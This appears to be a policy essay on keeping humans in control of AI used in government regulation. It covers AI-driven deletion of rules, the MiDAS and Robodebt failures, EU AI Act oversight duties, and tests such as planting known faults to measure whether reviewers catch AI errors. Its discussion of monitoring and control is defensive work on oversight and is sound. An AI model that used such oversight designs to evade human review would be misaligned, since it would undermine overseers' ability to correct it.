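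In SweetREX, staff who agree with a deletion and its rationale don't need to add anything, so the official reason for an unchallenged deletion would probably be one the model wrote. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that an agency can't tell which factors a model weighed, so the agency might unknowingly rely on an improper one. DOGE, by contrast, claimed that its "evidence-backed flags" would protect agencies in court. A written reason for each section does help a court if someone at the agency has checked it and would give the same reason.

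Ascher thinks an agency that merely proofreads a model's output may fail in its duties, but calls the argument reasonable but untested. A careful human check might fully satisfy a court, though it would use up much of the time the DOT hoped to save.

ACUS had earlier given more cautious advice. In *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023), it recognised that such tools could help agencies find outdated or redundant rules, typing errors, wrong cross-references and overlaps, and it set out good practice for choosing and using them. An April 2023 ACUS committee draft expressly left out harder tasks, such as identifying rules to eliminate to reduce burdens, because the risks and benefits were still unclear. Two years later, DOGE was offering HUD a tool for that task. Public Citizen points out that ACUS also advises agencies to disclose their use of AI, which would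 have answered most of the questions about SweetREX.

### When silence means "delete"

A default matters most for the rules that nobody examines. Suppose a tool reads a department's regulations and flags 500 sections for deletion, of which 400 are useless and 100 protect somebody. Staff have time to examine 200, chosen at random, and they judge every one correctly. They find 160 useless sections and 40 useful ones. The default determines whether the other 300 are kept or deleted.

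| Result for the 500 flagged sections | Silence means "delete" | Silence means "keep" |
|---|---|---|
| Useless sections deleted | 400 | 160 |
| Useless sections left in force | 0 | 240 |
| Useful sections deleted | 60 | 0 |
| Useful sections left in force | 40 | 100 |

The tool, the staff and their judgements are identical, but the two rulebooks differ by 300 sections. In both cases the department can truthfully report that people were free to overrule the AI.

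Which result is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. Deleting by default removes 240 more useless sections at the cost of 60 useful ones, a ratio of four to one. It is the better default if losing a useful section does less than four times the harm of leaving a useless one in force. In general, if p is the share of flagged sections that deserve deletion, deleting by default is better when:

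harm of losing a useful section / harm of keeping a useless one < p / (1 − p)

If p is 95%, the threshold rises to 19, so a very accurate tool can justify deleting many minor rules by default. A department can estimate p before it chooses. If people carefully examine 100 flagged sections drawn at random and 80 deserve deletion, p is 80%, give or take about eight percentage points.

The harms of keeping a useless section or deleting a useful one are harder to estimate, but keeping a useless one is easier to correct. Firms will complain about a useless section that costs them money, and the department can delete it next year. Restoring a useful section takes a new proposal, another round of comments and another final rule. The tenants it protected may never have heard of it, so they are unlikely to ask for it back.

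SweetREX's instructions let staff recommend a "direct final rule" for changes they expect to be uncontroversial. Such a rule normally takes effect unless someone files a significant objection. A section that the model has misread could therefore be deleted because a busy official accepted the recommendation and nobody outside the agency saw the notice. The instructions reserve this route for minor corrections, obsolete provisions and similar cases, but someone has to recognise when a case doesn't qualify.

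A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 has the opposite default, so a rule stays if the agency does nothing. According to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026), an AI tool would flag redundant and outdated rules every year, and the agency would decide whether to act. The bill's sponsors say they don't want "automatic cuts". The weakness is that the 240 useless sections could reappear on the list every year until people stopped reading it.

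A department could use different defaults for different changes. It could let corrections to broken cross-references go through unless someone objects, but require a named person to approve the deletion of anything that protects the public. Flagged sections that nobody has examined could stay in force, and the department could publish a list of them with the date the tool first flagged each one. Tenants and firms could then argue for or against a section before anyone decides, and a growing list would show that the department has too few reviewers.

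The same choice arises when an oversight cycle revises its own measures. Suppose the inspectorate's AI proposes to drop the count of appeals because appeals have fallen so far at most of the forty offices that the count no longer separates good offices from bad. This could be statistically sound. But if the default is to delete the count when nobody responds, it disappears from next year's report, and an inspector who later wants to know what happened to the appeals will have no recent numbers to start from. Keeping it by default leaves the inspectorate with a measure that makes Northgate look better than it is. Until somebody finds out why appeals fell, the inspectorate could keep counting them, stop using them to rank the offices, and add a count of disputes that the chat service closed.

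## Deciding which functions people keep

The inspectorate could keep counting appeals at almost no cost. Most other work that people could keep doing is expensive, and no regulator can afford all of it, so a regulator has to choose its retained functions, the parts of the oversight cycle it deliberately reserves for people. Three failures of automated government decisions help with that choice, because in each one somebody eventually noticed what the institution had missed.

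### Who noticed when the system was wrong

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits, and often let it decide the cases. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the claim against her only at the end.

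Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of appeals upheld the accusation of fraud. Appeals should have exposed the false accusations, but the auditor also found that in 2014 the unemployment agency had failed to notify people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time.

Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a non-profit project for claimants, gave an early public warning. He told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators could be good in itself, but that the state was searching too broadly and catching innocent people. That same month, the agency stopped letting the computer decide cases alone. It was much slower to reopen old cases, and the governor's office said state law barred it from reopening any more than a year old. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander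 Levin, a member of Congress, replied that the US Department of Labor disagreed where the state had broken federal rules. Levin asked for a review. According to The Guardian, its first results covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided, and 93% of the decisions were wrong.

The final results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Of the fraud findings from the period, 4,955 had gone through an appeal and 62,784 had not. The agency reviewed all of the second group:

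| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often, but 44% were still wrong. The comparison covers only people who received a penalty, so it leaves out flags that investigators dismissed. Suppose the computer's flags were equally unreliable in both groups and the investigators upheld every genuine one. Out of 100 flags, 15 would be genuine and 85 false. To end up with a 44% error rate, the investigators must have upheld about 12 of the false flags and dismissed the other 73, which would be very good work. But nothing suggests that the agency assigned cases at random. If it sent investigators the more suspicious ones, their error rate could have been lower even if they had no skill at spotting false flags.

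Staff repeatedly missed errors caused by averaging quarterly wages. These errors accounted for 72% of the reversals in an interim count of cases with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If someone earns $6,000 in the first month of a quarter and then loses her job, averaging makes it look as if she earned $2,000 in each month, including the two when she claimed benefits.

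Australia made much the same mistake. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly over the year and demanded money back when the result didn't match what they had reported. Terry Carney, the welfare scholar whose work Deloitte's report later cited, was then a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister said that Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful in March 2017, and that the tribunal ruled against averaging in at least 424 decisions.

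The department that ran Robodebt did not appeal against Carney's decisions or change its method. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that a royal commission later found the department "felt free to reject the reasoning". Another 114 tribunal decisions had accepted averaging, though the commissioner found that these were made without considering the relevant law. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* acknowledges that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. Carney had identified the problem correctly, but nobody in the department had to respond to him, so it took a court to end the scheme.

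People outside the agency also exposed the Dutch childcare benefits affair, where case officers could not in practice override a high-risk label. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented parents who had lost their benefits. Members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed ministers about such cases before the parliamentary inquiry of 2020.

Gray, Carney and González Pérez all worked outside the agency concerned and dealt with the people it had accused. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of complaints and appeals. It is weaker evidence against the agency's own staff, because three scandals are a biased sample. Faults that a caseworker spots in the first week and somebody fixes don't become scandals.

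### Four tests for keeping a function

Because no single source explains which functions to reserve for people, the four tests below combine the lessons of these failures with research on automation and the theory of experimentalist oversight. A "yes" to any test is a reason to keep people involved.

1. Visibility: if this step went wrong, would the rest of the cycle fail to notice?
2. Success: does this step fix what counts as success?
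3. Answerability: does its authority depend on a person answering for it?
4. Recovery: would the skill take a long time to rebuild?

The visibility test follows from the warning in *Minimal Oversight* that a process can keep producing good output while destroying the information people need to judge it. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gives a physical example. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its software indicated to the operator that the machine had not delivered the dose, so she might give it again, and only the patients, who felt pain, could tell her otherwise.

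The success test comes from Sabel and Zeitlin, who describe participants treating goals as provisional and revising them together. It also addresses Sahoo's concern that a system could keep pursuing the values of 2026 long after people have changed their minds.

Answerability matters because peer review relies on people giving reasons to others who can judge them, and because American law expects an agency to explain its rules. A language model can write an excellent explanation, but it has no career or reputation to lose, and citizens can't vote it out. Elish also thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, provided they had real control, since society can't hold machines accountable in the same way.

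The recovery test applies Sienicki and Sienicki's question of whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". Elish describes what can happen when it doesn't. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The plane began to stall, meaning its wings were losing lift. Pilots learn early in their training to lower the nose in a stall, but one of the crew kept raising it. The plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft, and their loss of manual skill is a main cause of the crash in some accounts. Elish also points out that automation has made air travel much safer overall. The crash is therefore a reason to practise manual flight rather than to remove the autopilot.

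Taken literally, the visibility test would reserve far too much work for people. Nobody later in the cycle sees the cases that the screening software misses, so people would have to screen all 10,000 reports themselves. A regulator can instead let AI do the screening and have examiners read a random sample of the unflagged reports, which makes the software's errors visible. When a step raises only the visibility problem, a check like this is worth looking for before reserving the whole step.

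### Seven functions and what they cost

The table applies the tests to seven candidates. In most of them, people keep only part of the work.

| Function | What people keep | Tests that favour keeping it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and measures | The final choice of each | Visibility, success, answerability | Long arguments and slower revision |
| Choosing what to look for | A share of the topics for checks and inspections | Visibility, success | Some searches find nothing |
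| First-hand inspection and interviews | Visits, phone calls and conversations | Visibility, recovery | About 100 hours per inspection |
| Complaints and appeals | Hearing disputes and responding to patterns in them | Visibility, answerability | Many complaints lead nowhere |
| Reasons in peer review | Explaining results and questioning other people's | Answerability, recovery | Managers' time |
| The decision to revise | Approving changes that affect people's protection | Success, answerability | Useful changes wait in a queue |
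| Suspending the AI and working without it | Authority to stop it, and regular practice | Answerability, recovery | Lower output during practice |

People can let AI choose some of what to look for. AI will notice combinations that no examiner would think of, but it tends to search for problems that resemble past ones. An inspectorate could let AI choose three of its four inspection topics each year and leave the fourth to inspectors who have been talking to caseworkers. Some of the inspectors' ideas will be worthless, but if all of them look sensible in advance, the inspectors may be repeating what the system would have chosen.

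There is a stronger case for keeping first-hand inspection with people, because the system often has no record of what matters, such as the lender's spoken instruction to leave refusals alone. Inspectors also need practice to recognize when a loan officer has stopped talking because the branch manager walked in, and that skill would take years to rebuild if it were lost. AI can still prepare for the visit and write up the inspector's notes.

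Handling complaints and appeals involves two jobs. One is to hear individual disputes, with the power to change the result. The other is to respond when many people win for the same reason, which Robodebt failed to do. It would help to require a named official to appeal, change the method, or publish a reason for continuing after a tribunal rejects the same method, say, five times. Under that rule, the department would have had to respond long before the 424th decision.

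The Robodebt royal commission recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear path to review and a plain explanation of the process, and letting independent experts examine the rules, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. In March 2026, Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney was still asking for a legislated framework for automated decisions, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

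In peer review, managers should at least continue to discuss the reasons for their results themselves, explaining their own and questioning one another's. This takes time from running their offices, so it makes sense to limit these discussions to findings that might change what the offices do.

People can keep the decision to revise without doing the drafting, as long as a named official must approve any change that removes a protection or drops a measure.

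The person with the authority to suspend the AI needs to know in advance what would justify doing so, and her staff need to know how to do the work without it. Replacing the system can also be slow. Bridge Michigan reports that the state awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS and expected the new system to take two years to put into operation. Until a replacement is ready, staff either use the old system or do the work by hand.

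### Tasks that AI can take over

A task that raises none of the four problems is a good candidate for delegation if the system does it well. Examples include extracting text from scanned pages, checking that totals add up, removing duplicate submissions and finding broken cross-references. Errors in these tasks tend to show up later or are easy to check, and a new employee could learn the work in a week. AI can also prepare a first draft of almost anything, but whoever signs it must have time to read it.

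In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) bases delegation on how much human discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is well tested, he would rely mainly or entirely on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, he would have people decide alone. In mixed cases, he would leave the decision to people unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

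Green's questions complement the four tests by assessing whether AI can do a job well, while the tests identify what else the cycle loses if it does. The job of screening reports might easily pass Green's questions, but regulators would still need a random sample to find the cases AI missed.

MiDAS shows why it helps to divide a task before delegating it. Comparing two sets of wage records requires no discretion, so a computer should do it. But in most of the reversed cases, the claimants had been overpaid without intending to cheat. The records could show a mismatch but not intent, which an accusation of fraud depended on. Michigan could have had the computer find the mismatches and a person ask Martin how she calculated her weekly pay.

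### The argument that human oversight doesn't work

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required people's involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes that hardly any evidence supports these policies. An office can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having somebody rubber-stamp the output. Discretion often makes matters worse, because people tend to override good advice and accept bad advice. In London, police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher in doing so toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same risk score.

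Overseeing an algorithm may also be close to impossible. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green thinks training can reduce automation bias but can't eliminate it.

He then argues that requiring human involvement can do harm by making people feel safe about a system that nobody should be using. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief and the suppliers had chosen to use the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

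Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the press blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that they should have left running, but their control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks.

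Regulators still assume that human oversight works, which Green disputes. In *Composing the future*, Dominic Holland (2025), the FCA's director of market oversight, called a human in the loop "essential to ensure AI is safe and responsible" but gave no evidence that it works. The most autonomous AI in the FCA's own plan still needs a person's approval at key steps, so much of the plan's safety depends on whether that person catches mistakes.

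### What survives the argument

Green limits his criticism to "human judgment at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision". Most of the seven retained functions happen at other times. Neither an official choosing next year's measures nor an inspector interviewing loan officers is trying to out-predict a machine. These functions are closer to the institutional oversight Green proposes instead. Under his proposal, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it.

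Green's criticism does apply to anyone whose main safeguard is a person approving individual outputs. Some evidence favours that safeguard. Green cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the Michigan investigators may have dismissed most of the false flags they saw. But Green is right to put the burden of proof on whoever relies on the safeguard. A regulator should count an approver as a safeguard only if it has evidence from its own office that she catches errors.

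An approver can't fix a bad rule by checking carefully that it was applied correctly. If an Australian official had checked every Robodebt case, she could have confirmed that the income was correctly averaged and sent the letter. A lawyer quoted by IDM summarised the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but that would have helped only if the person could also question the use of averaging. Terry Carney could question it because his job as a tribunal member was to decide whether the debt was lawful.

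Regulators can address Elish's concern by holding people responsible for what they control. If a manager gives an examiner 150 files a week that each need an hour, the manager should answer for the files nobody read. The regulator can record who set the caseload, what the approver could see and whether she had the power to refuse. A newspaper may still blame her when a scandal breaks, but an inquiry can use the record as evidence. Moral crumple zones aren't inevitable. In the Therac-25 case, investigators had spent months on the accidents and found the manufacturer at fault by the time the public learned of them, and the technicians escaped blame.

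Having people keep a function can still be the wrong choice. If an office has no evidence that its reviewers catch anything, and the errors are easy to find by sampling, it could delegate the reviews to AI and spend the time saved on inspections.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty, and places most of it on the provider, the organisation that develops a system. According to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to:

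- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has a separate duty to find the people who will oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, these people need competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a serious enough risk, it must also suspend its use.

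These requirements cover some of what Elish's operators lacked, such as information and the authority to intervene. But they require only that people be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, and someone who is aware of it can still approve a bad recommendation. Neither article specifies how many errors an overseer has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining effective oversight as a challenge and testing for compliance as likely to be complex. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

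Much of this may not apply to a regulator's own tools. The Act lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, essential services and law enforcement, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. A program that ranks banks' annual returns would probably fall outside them, unless the regulator used it for law enforcement. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies a system that decides who gets public benefits as high-risk, so an EU office like Northgate would have to comply. Adding a human approver wouldn't exempt it, because the Commission's draft guidelines say human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

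The duties for systems in the eight areas apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A regulator not covered by these duties can still borrow the list from Article 14, but it would have to add enough time for each case and some evidence that the people are catching errors, both of which the article leaves out.

### A budget of 30,000 hours

Suppose the invented regulator with 10,000 reports has grown and now has 30,000 staff hours a year, or about 18 full-time people. AI still screens the reports, and the regulator now allows eight hours for each one that a person examines. Half of that is for reading, and the rest is for checking the report against the firm's records and writing down a conclusion. Its basic work is as follows:

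| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged reports | 585 × 8 | 4,680 |
| Random unflagged reports | 500 × 8 | 4,000 |
| Inspections | 40 × 100 | 4,000 |
| Total | | 12,680 |

This leaves 17,320 hours. Without AI screening, spending eight hours on every report would take 80,000 hours, so the rest of the budget depends on the software.

The regulator would need to read about 2,440 unflagged reports to be fairly sure of finding a missed case. That would take another 15,520 hours and leave only 1,800 for everything else. It would have a better estimate of what its software misses, but hardly any time to act on the roughly 90 problems it had already found.

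A more balanced plan might look like this:

| Work | Basis | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating confirmed problems | 90 × 80 hours | 7,200 |
| Complaints and appeals | 1,000 complaints at 1.5 hours and 50 appeals at 20 hours | 2,500 |
| Goals, search topics and decisions to revise | Meetings, preparation and written reasons | 1,500 |
| Peer review | Reading and live sessions | 1,200 |
| Working without AI | 18 people for two weeks | 1,350 |
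| Training, management and reserve | What remains | 3,570 |
| Total | | 17,320 |

The times are guesses, and a real regulator should replace them with its own figures. Investigation gets the largest share because finding a problem helps nobody until someone deals with it. The complaints figure is for a person reading every complaint. With 20,000 complaints instead of 1,000, people could read only the unusual ones and a random sample, and still hear all the appeals.

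Examiners would still do useful work during the two weeks without AI, though more slowly. They would choose reports themselves, read them without summaries and decide what to do. At eight hours per report, they would finish about 168. The regulator could save some hours by using those weeks for part of its random sample, provided that examiners also practise choosing cases.

Together, the random sample, the inspections and the retained functions in the second table take 14,550 hours, just under half the budget. This equals almost nine full-time jobs, so a finance director may well ask for a cut. If the regulator has to give up 2,000 hours, halving the random sample would probably do the least lasting damage, because the regulator can usually pool the smaller sample with next year's. Cutting the inspections or the weeks without AI would save money just as quickly, but examiners who have gone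 five years without doing the work themselves can't make up the lost practice in the sixth year.

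## Testing whether people are still in control

A regulator can fund the equivalent of almost nine full-time jobs in human oversight without knowing whether those people still change any results. Requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't settle this, because the list of approvals looks the same whether the examiner reads everything or nothing.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct the AI's output, along with their reasons, their training and the time they take. It warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight. A low rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose an examiner sees 1,000 recommendations and overrules ten. The AI may have been wrong ten times, in which case she caught every error. Or it may have been wrong 100 times, and she approved the other 90. In general:

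share overruled = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that she catches, and f is the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrules. Her log gives only the total.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI that writes and tests software, Ghanem (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That suspicion is fair only after thousands of cases. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer has seen 200, there is an 82% chance that the AI made no errors in those cases. To measure c, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches, the regulator needs cases whose faults it already knows.

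### Planting known faults

A seeded test slips such cases into the normal workload:

1. Someone outside the reviewing team takes old reports and adds a fault to each, or reuses cases in which an investigation confirmed one. They write down what a competent reviewer should find.
2. They run the reports through the AI and keep those it wrongly passes, because the test is whether people catch what the AI misses.
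3. They add a similar number of sound reports, so that a reviewer can't score well by objecting to everything.
4. They feed both sets into the queue over several weeks. Reviewers know that tests happen but not which files are tests.
5. They count the faults caught, remove the test files before anyone writes to a firm, and show reviewers what they missed.

The test may also keep reviewers alert. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant because the automation was reliably right, and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied.

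The score will be too high if the faults are obvious, the altered files look odd, or the people being tested learn which month the test runs. Ghanem recommends treating the test cases as sensitive and rotating them.

### What 51 out of 60 shows

Suppose reviewers catch 51 of 60 planted faults, or 85%. Another 60 faults of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The Wilson interval, a standard calculation, puts the reviewers' true catch rate between about 74% and 92%, with 95% confidence.

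Nine misses in 60 is enough to reject a claim that they catch 95%. If they did, nine or more misses would happen only about three times in 1,000.

It isn't enough to show that they have got worse. Suppose they caught 57 of 60 last year, which is 95%. Even if their true rate had been 90% in both years, the two scores would differ by six or more about one time in ten. The number of faults needed in each year to tell two catch rates apart is roughly:

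n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 85% from 95% therefore requires 7.84 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 140 faults a year. At the earlier budget's eight hours per report, 140 faulty reports would take 1,120 hours, compared with 480 for 60, and the sound reports would take additional time.

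An average catch rate of 85% can also hide a weak reviewer or a type of fault that reviewers often miss. If six reviewers each saw ten faults, five of them might have missed three in total while the sixth missed six. Or the group might have caught all 30 wrong totals but only 21 of 30 omissions, which is 70% of the more dangerous fault. The average also covers only the kinds of fault that the testers thought of.

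The regulator should choose a minimum catch rate before the test, because any score will seem acceptable to somebody once it is known. If the minimum is 80% and the test contains 60 faults, catching 55 or more puts the whole confidence interval above the minimum. Catching 41 or fewer puts the whole interval below it, and the regulator should then stop counting human approval as a safeguard and have people do the serious cases themselves. A score in between, such as 51, is inconclusive and calls for another round.

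Returning the task won't help if reviewers failed because they had seven minutes per file. They need the time as well.

### Reading the original again, blind

Real files can contain errors that no tester would invent. In a blind second review, the regulator draws perhaps 100 files at random from those where the reviewer agreed with the AI. It removes the AI's summary and score and the reviewer's decision, and a different examiner judges the original material. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing a sample of agreements to detect rubber-stamping. Most audits of cases where the reviewer overruled the AI would miss rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who never disagrees produces no such cases.

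Two careful people often disagree, so a raw disagreement rate can mislead. The regulator should have two people read some files blind to find out how often that happens. It also needs a third person to settle each disagreement without knowing who reached which conclusion. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* reported data suggesting that AI support had influenced auditors' ratings of mental health services. Because nobody had independently reviewed the disputed cases, the study couldn't establish whether the ratings had become better or worse.

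Suppose the blind readers disagree with 30 of the 100 original decisions, and the third person sides with the blind reader 22 times. If both ways of working were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The regulator should then have people judge that kind of file before they see the AI's view. If the third person instead sides with the original decisions 22 times, the AI is probably helping, and the regulator should keep the current arrangement.

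### Comparing time with length

The easiest test uses logs the regulator already has to compare the time a reviewer spent with the original document to the document's length. At 250 words a minute, a 200-page report with 400 words a page takes more than five hours to read. A reviewer who spent nine minutes on it could have read about six pages.

Reading six pages of a file may be enough if the reviewer knew which six she needed. A long time spent on a file is even weaker evidence of a careful review, since the file may have been open while she was away from her desk, and staff who hear about the test can leave files open on purpose. The regulator should also look at individual times, because nine files at three minutes each and one at four and a half hours average about half an hour.

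Time logs are better for finding impossible workloads than for judging individuals. If reviewers spend less time on many serious files than it takes to read the decisive section, the regulator should cut the caseload or, if it can't, stop calling the step human approval. Ghanem argues that when volume is high, people would catch more errors by setting strict limits on what the system may do and auditing a sample properly. This is plausible, but he presents it as an untested hypothesis.

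### Tracing a change back to somebody's reason

The test for revisions is whether a person had a reason for the change. An auditor picks ten changes from the past year and traces each one back from the final text, through the drafts, comments and meeting notes, to whoever first proposed it. She then asks the official who approved each change what problem it solved, what alternative they rejected and what evidence would have changed their decision.

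An idea can come from AI as long as the official can defend it. The record of a decision is inadequate if it leads back only to text that a model wrote and nobody examined, which could be the case for any deletion that SweetREX's users accepted without comment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a short reason for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, which would leave better evidence of human review.

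People are good at inventing reasons afterwards, and a model can write convincing meeting notes, so a dated note from before the AI's draft is better evidence than a fluent explanation in an interview. One missing reason hardly matters for minor corrections. But if nobody can explain a change that removed a protection, the regulator should reopen it and have people choose and justify such changes until a later test can trace them back to people's reasons.

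### Two weeks with the AI switched off

The two weeks without AI in the earlier budget can be a test as well as practice. The regulator switches off the scores, summaries and drafts, and records how long the switch-off takes. While staff work unaided, testers plant faults in the queue as before. The results show whether staff can still do the work and whether the fallback plan is realistic. Staff may also find that half the source documents were available only to the software.

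A regulator that tests its staff without the AI during a quiet fortnight will learn little about how they would cope in a crisis. Staff may also make a special effort during the test, or they may be out of practice. If they catch 60% of faults in the first week and 80% in the second, they probably still have the skill. Slower work isn't a failure, since speed was one reason for buying the AI.

If the catch rate stays below the minimum, or urgent cases go unanswered, the regulator can't yet do without the system, and giving all the work back to people at once would be reckless. The regulator could instead return a tenth of the files, pair weaker examiners with stronger ones, and delegate nothing further until the examiners pass the test.

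### Evidence on loss of skill

No regulator appears to have published results from such a period, so the evidence comes from other occupations. There is also little research on oversight, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most of it as either theory or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

The best-known field study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off by date. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.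 The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study's critics have good points. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. *Faster AI, Uneven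 Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with real skill loss.

Even with AI, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, below the 28.4% they had found before without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already fallen. But busier schedules or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

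A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres. The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors' rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between before and after was not statistically significant for either group.

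The experienced doctors' raw figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three, so the trial can't rule out a modest loss. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

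The colonoscopy studies are a good reason to test supervisors, but they can't be used to predict how much skill supervisors would lose, because the work is different. Endoscopists spot shapes on a screen within seconds, while supervisors compare documents over hours or days. The Polish doctors also kept practising on days without AI, whereas some supervisors may go years without comparing documents unaided.

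Financial analysts' work is much closer to supervision. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied their reports after the data company FactSet added generative AI to its platform in December 2023. Reports that cited FactSet covered more sources and topics and came out sooner, but their forecasts became less accurate on average, mainly among analysts with the most information to process. The study inferred exposure to the AI from citations to FactSet, not from records of who used it. The results suggest that overloaded supervisors could have similar problems, but they aren't evidence of lost skill because the study measured analysts while they were working with AI.

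*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial on debt-collection cases in which people with AI help reviewed files faster and more accurately. It also cites an experiment with 206 law students. Highlighting passages in a legal complaint cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A regulator could reasonably try highlighting original documents instead of summarising them. But the trial tested people while they had AI help, and they might do better or worse than before if they lost it.

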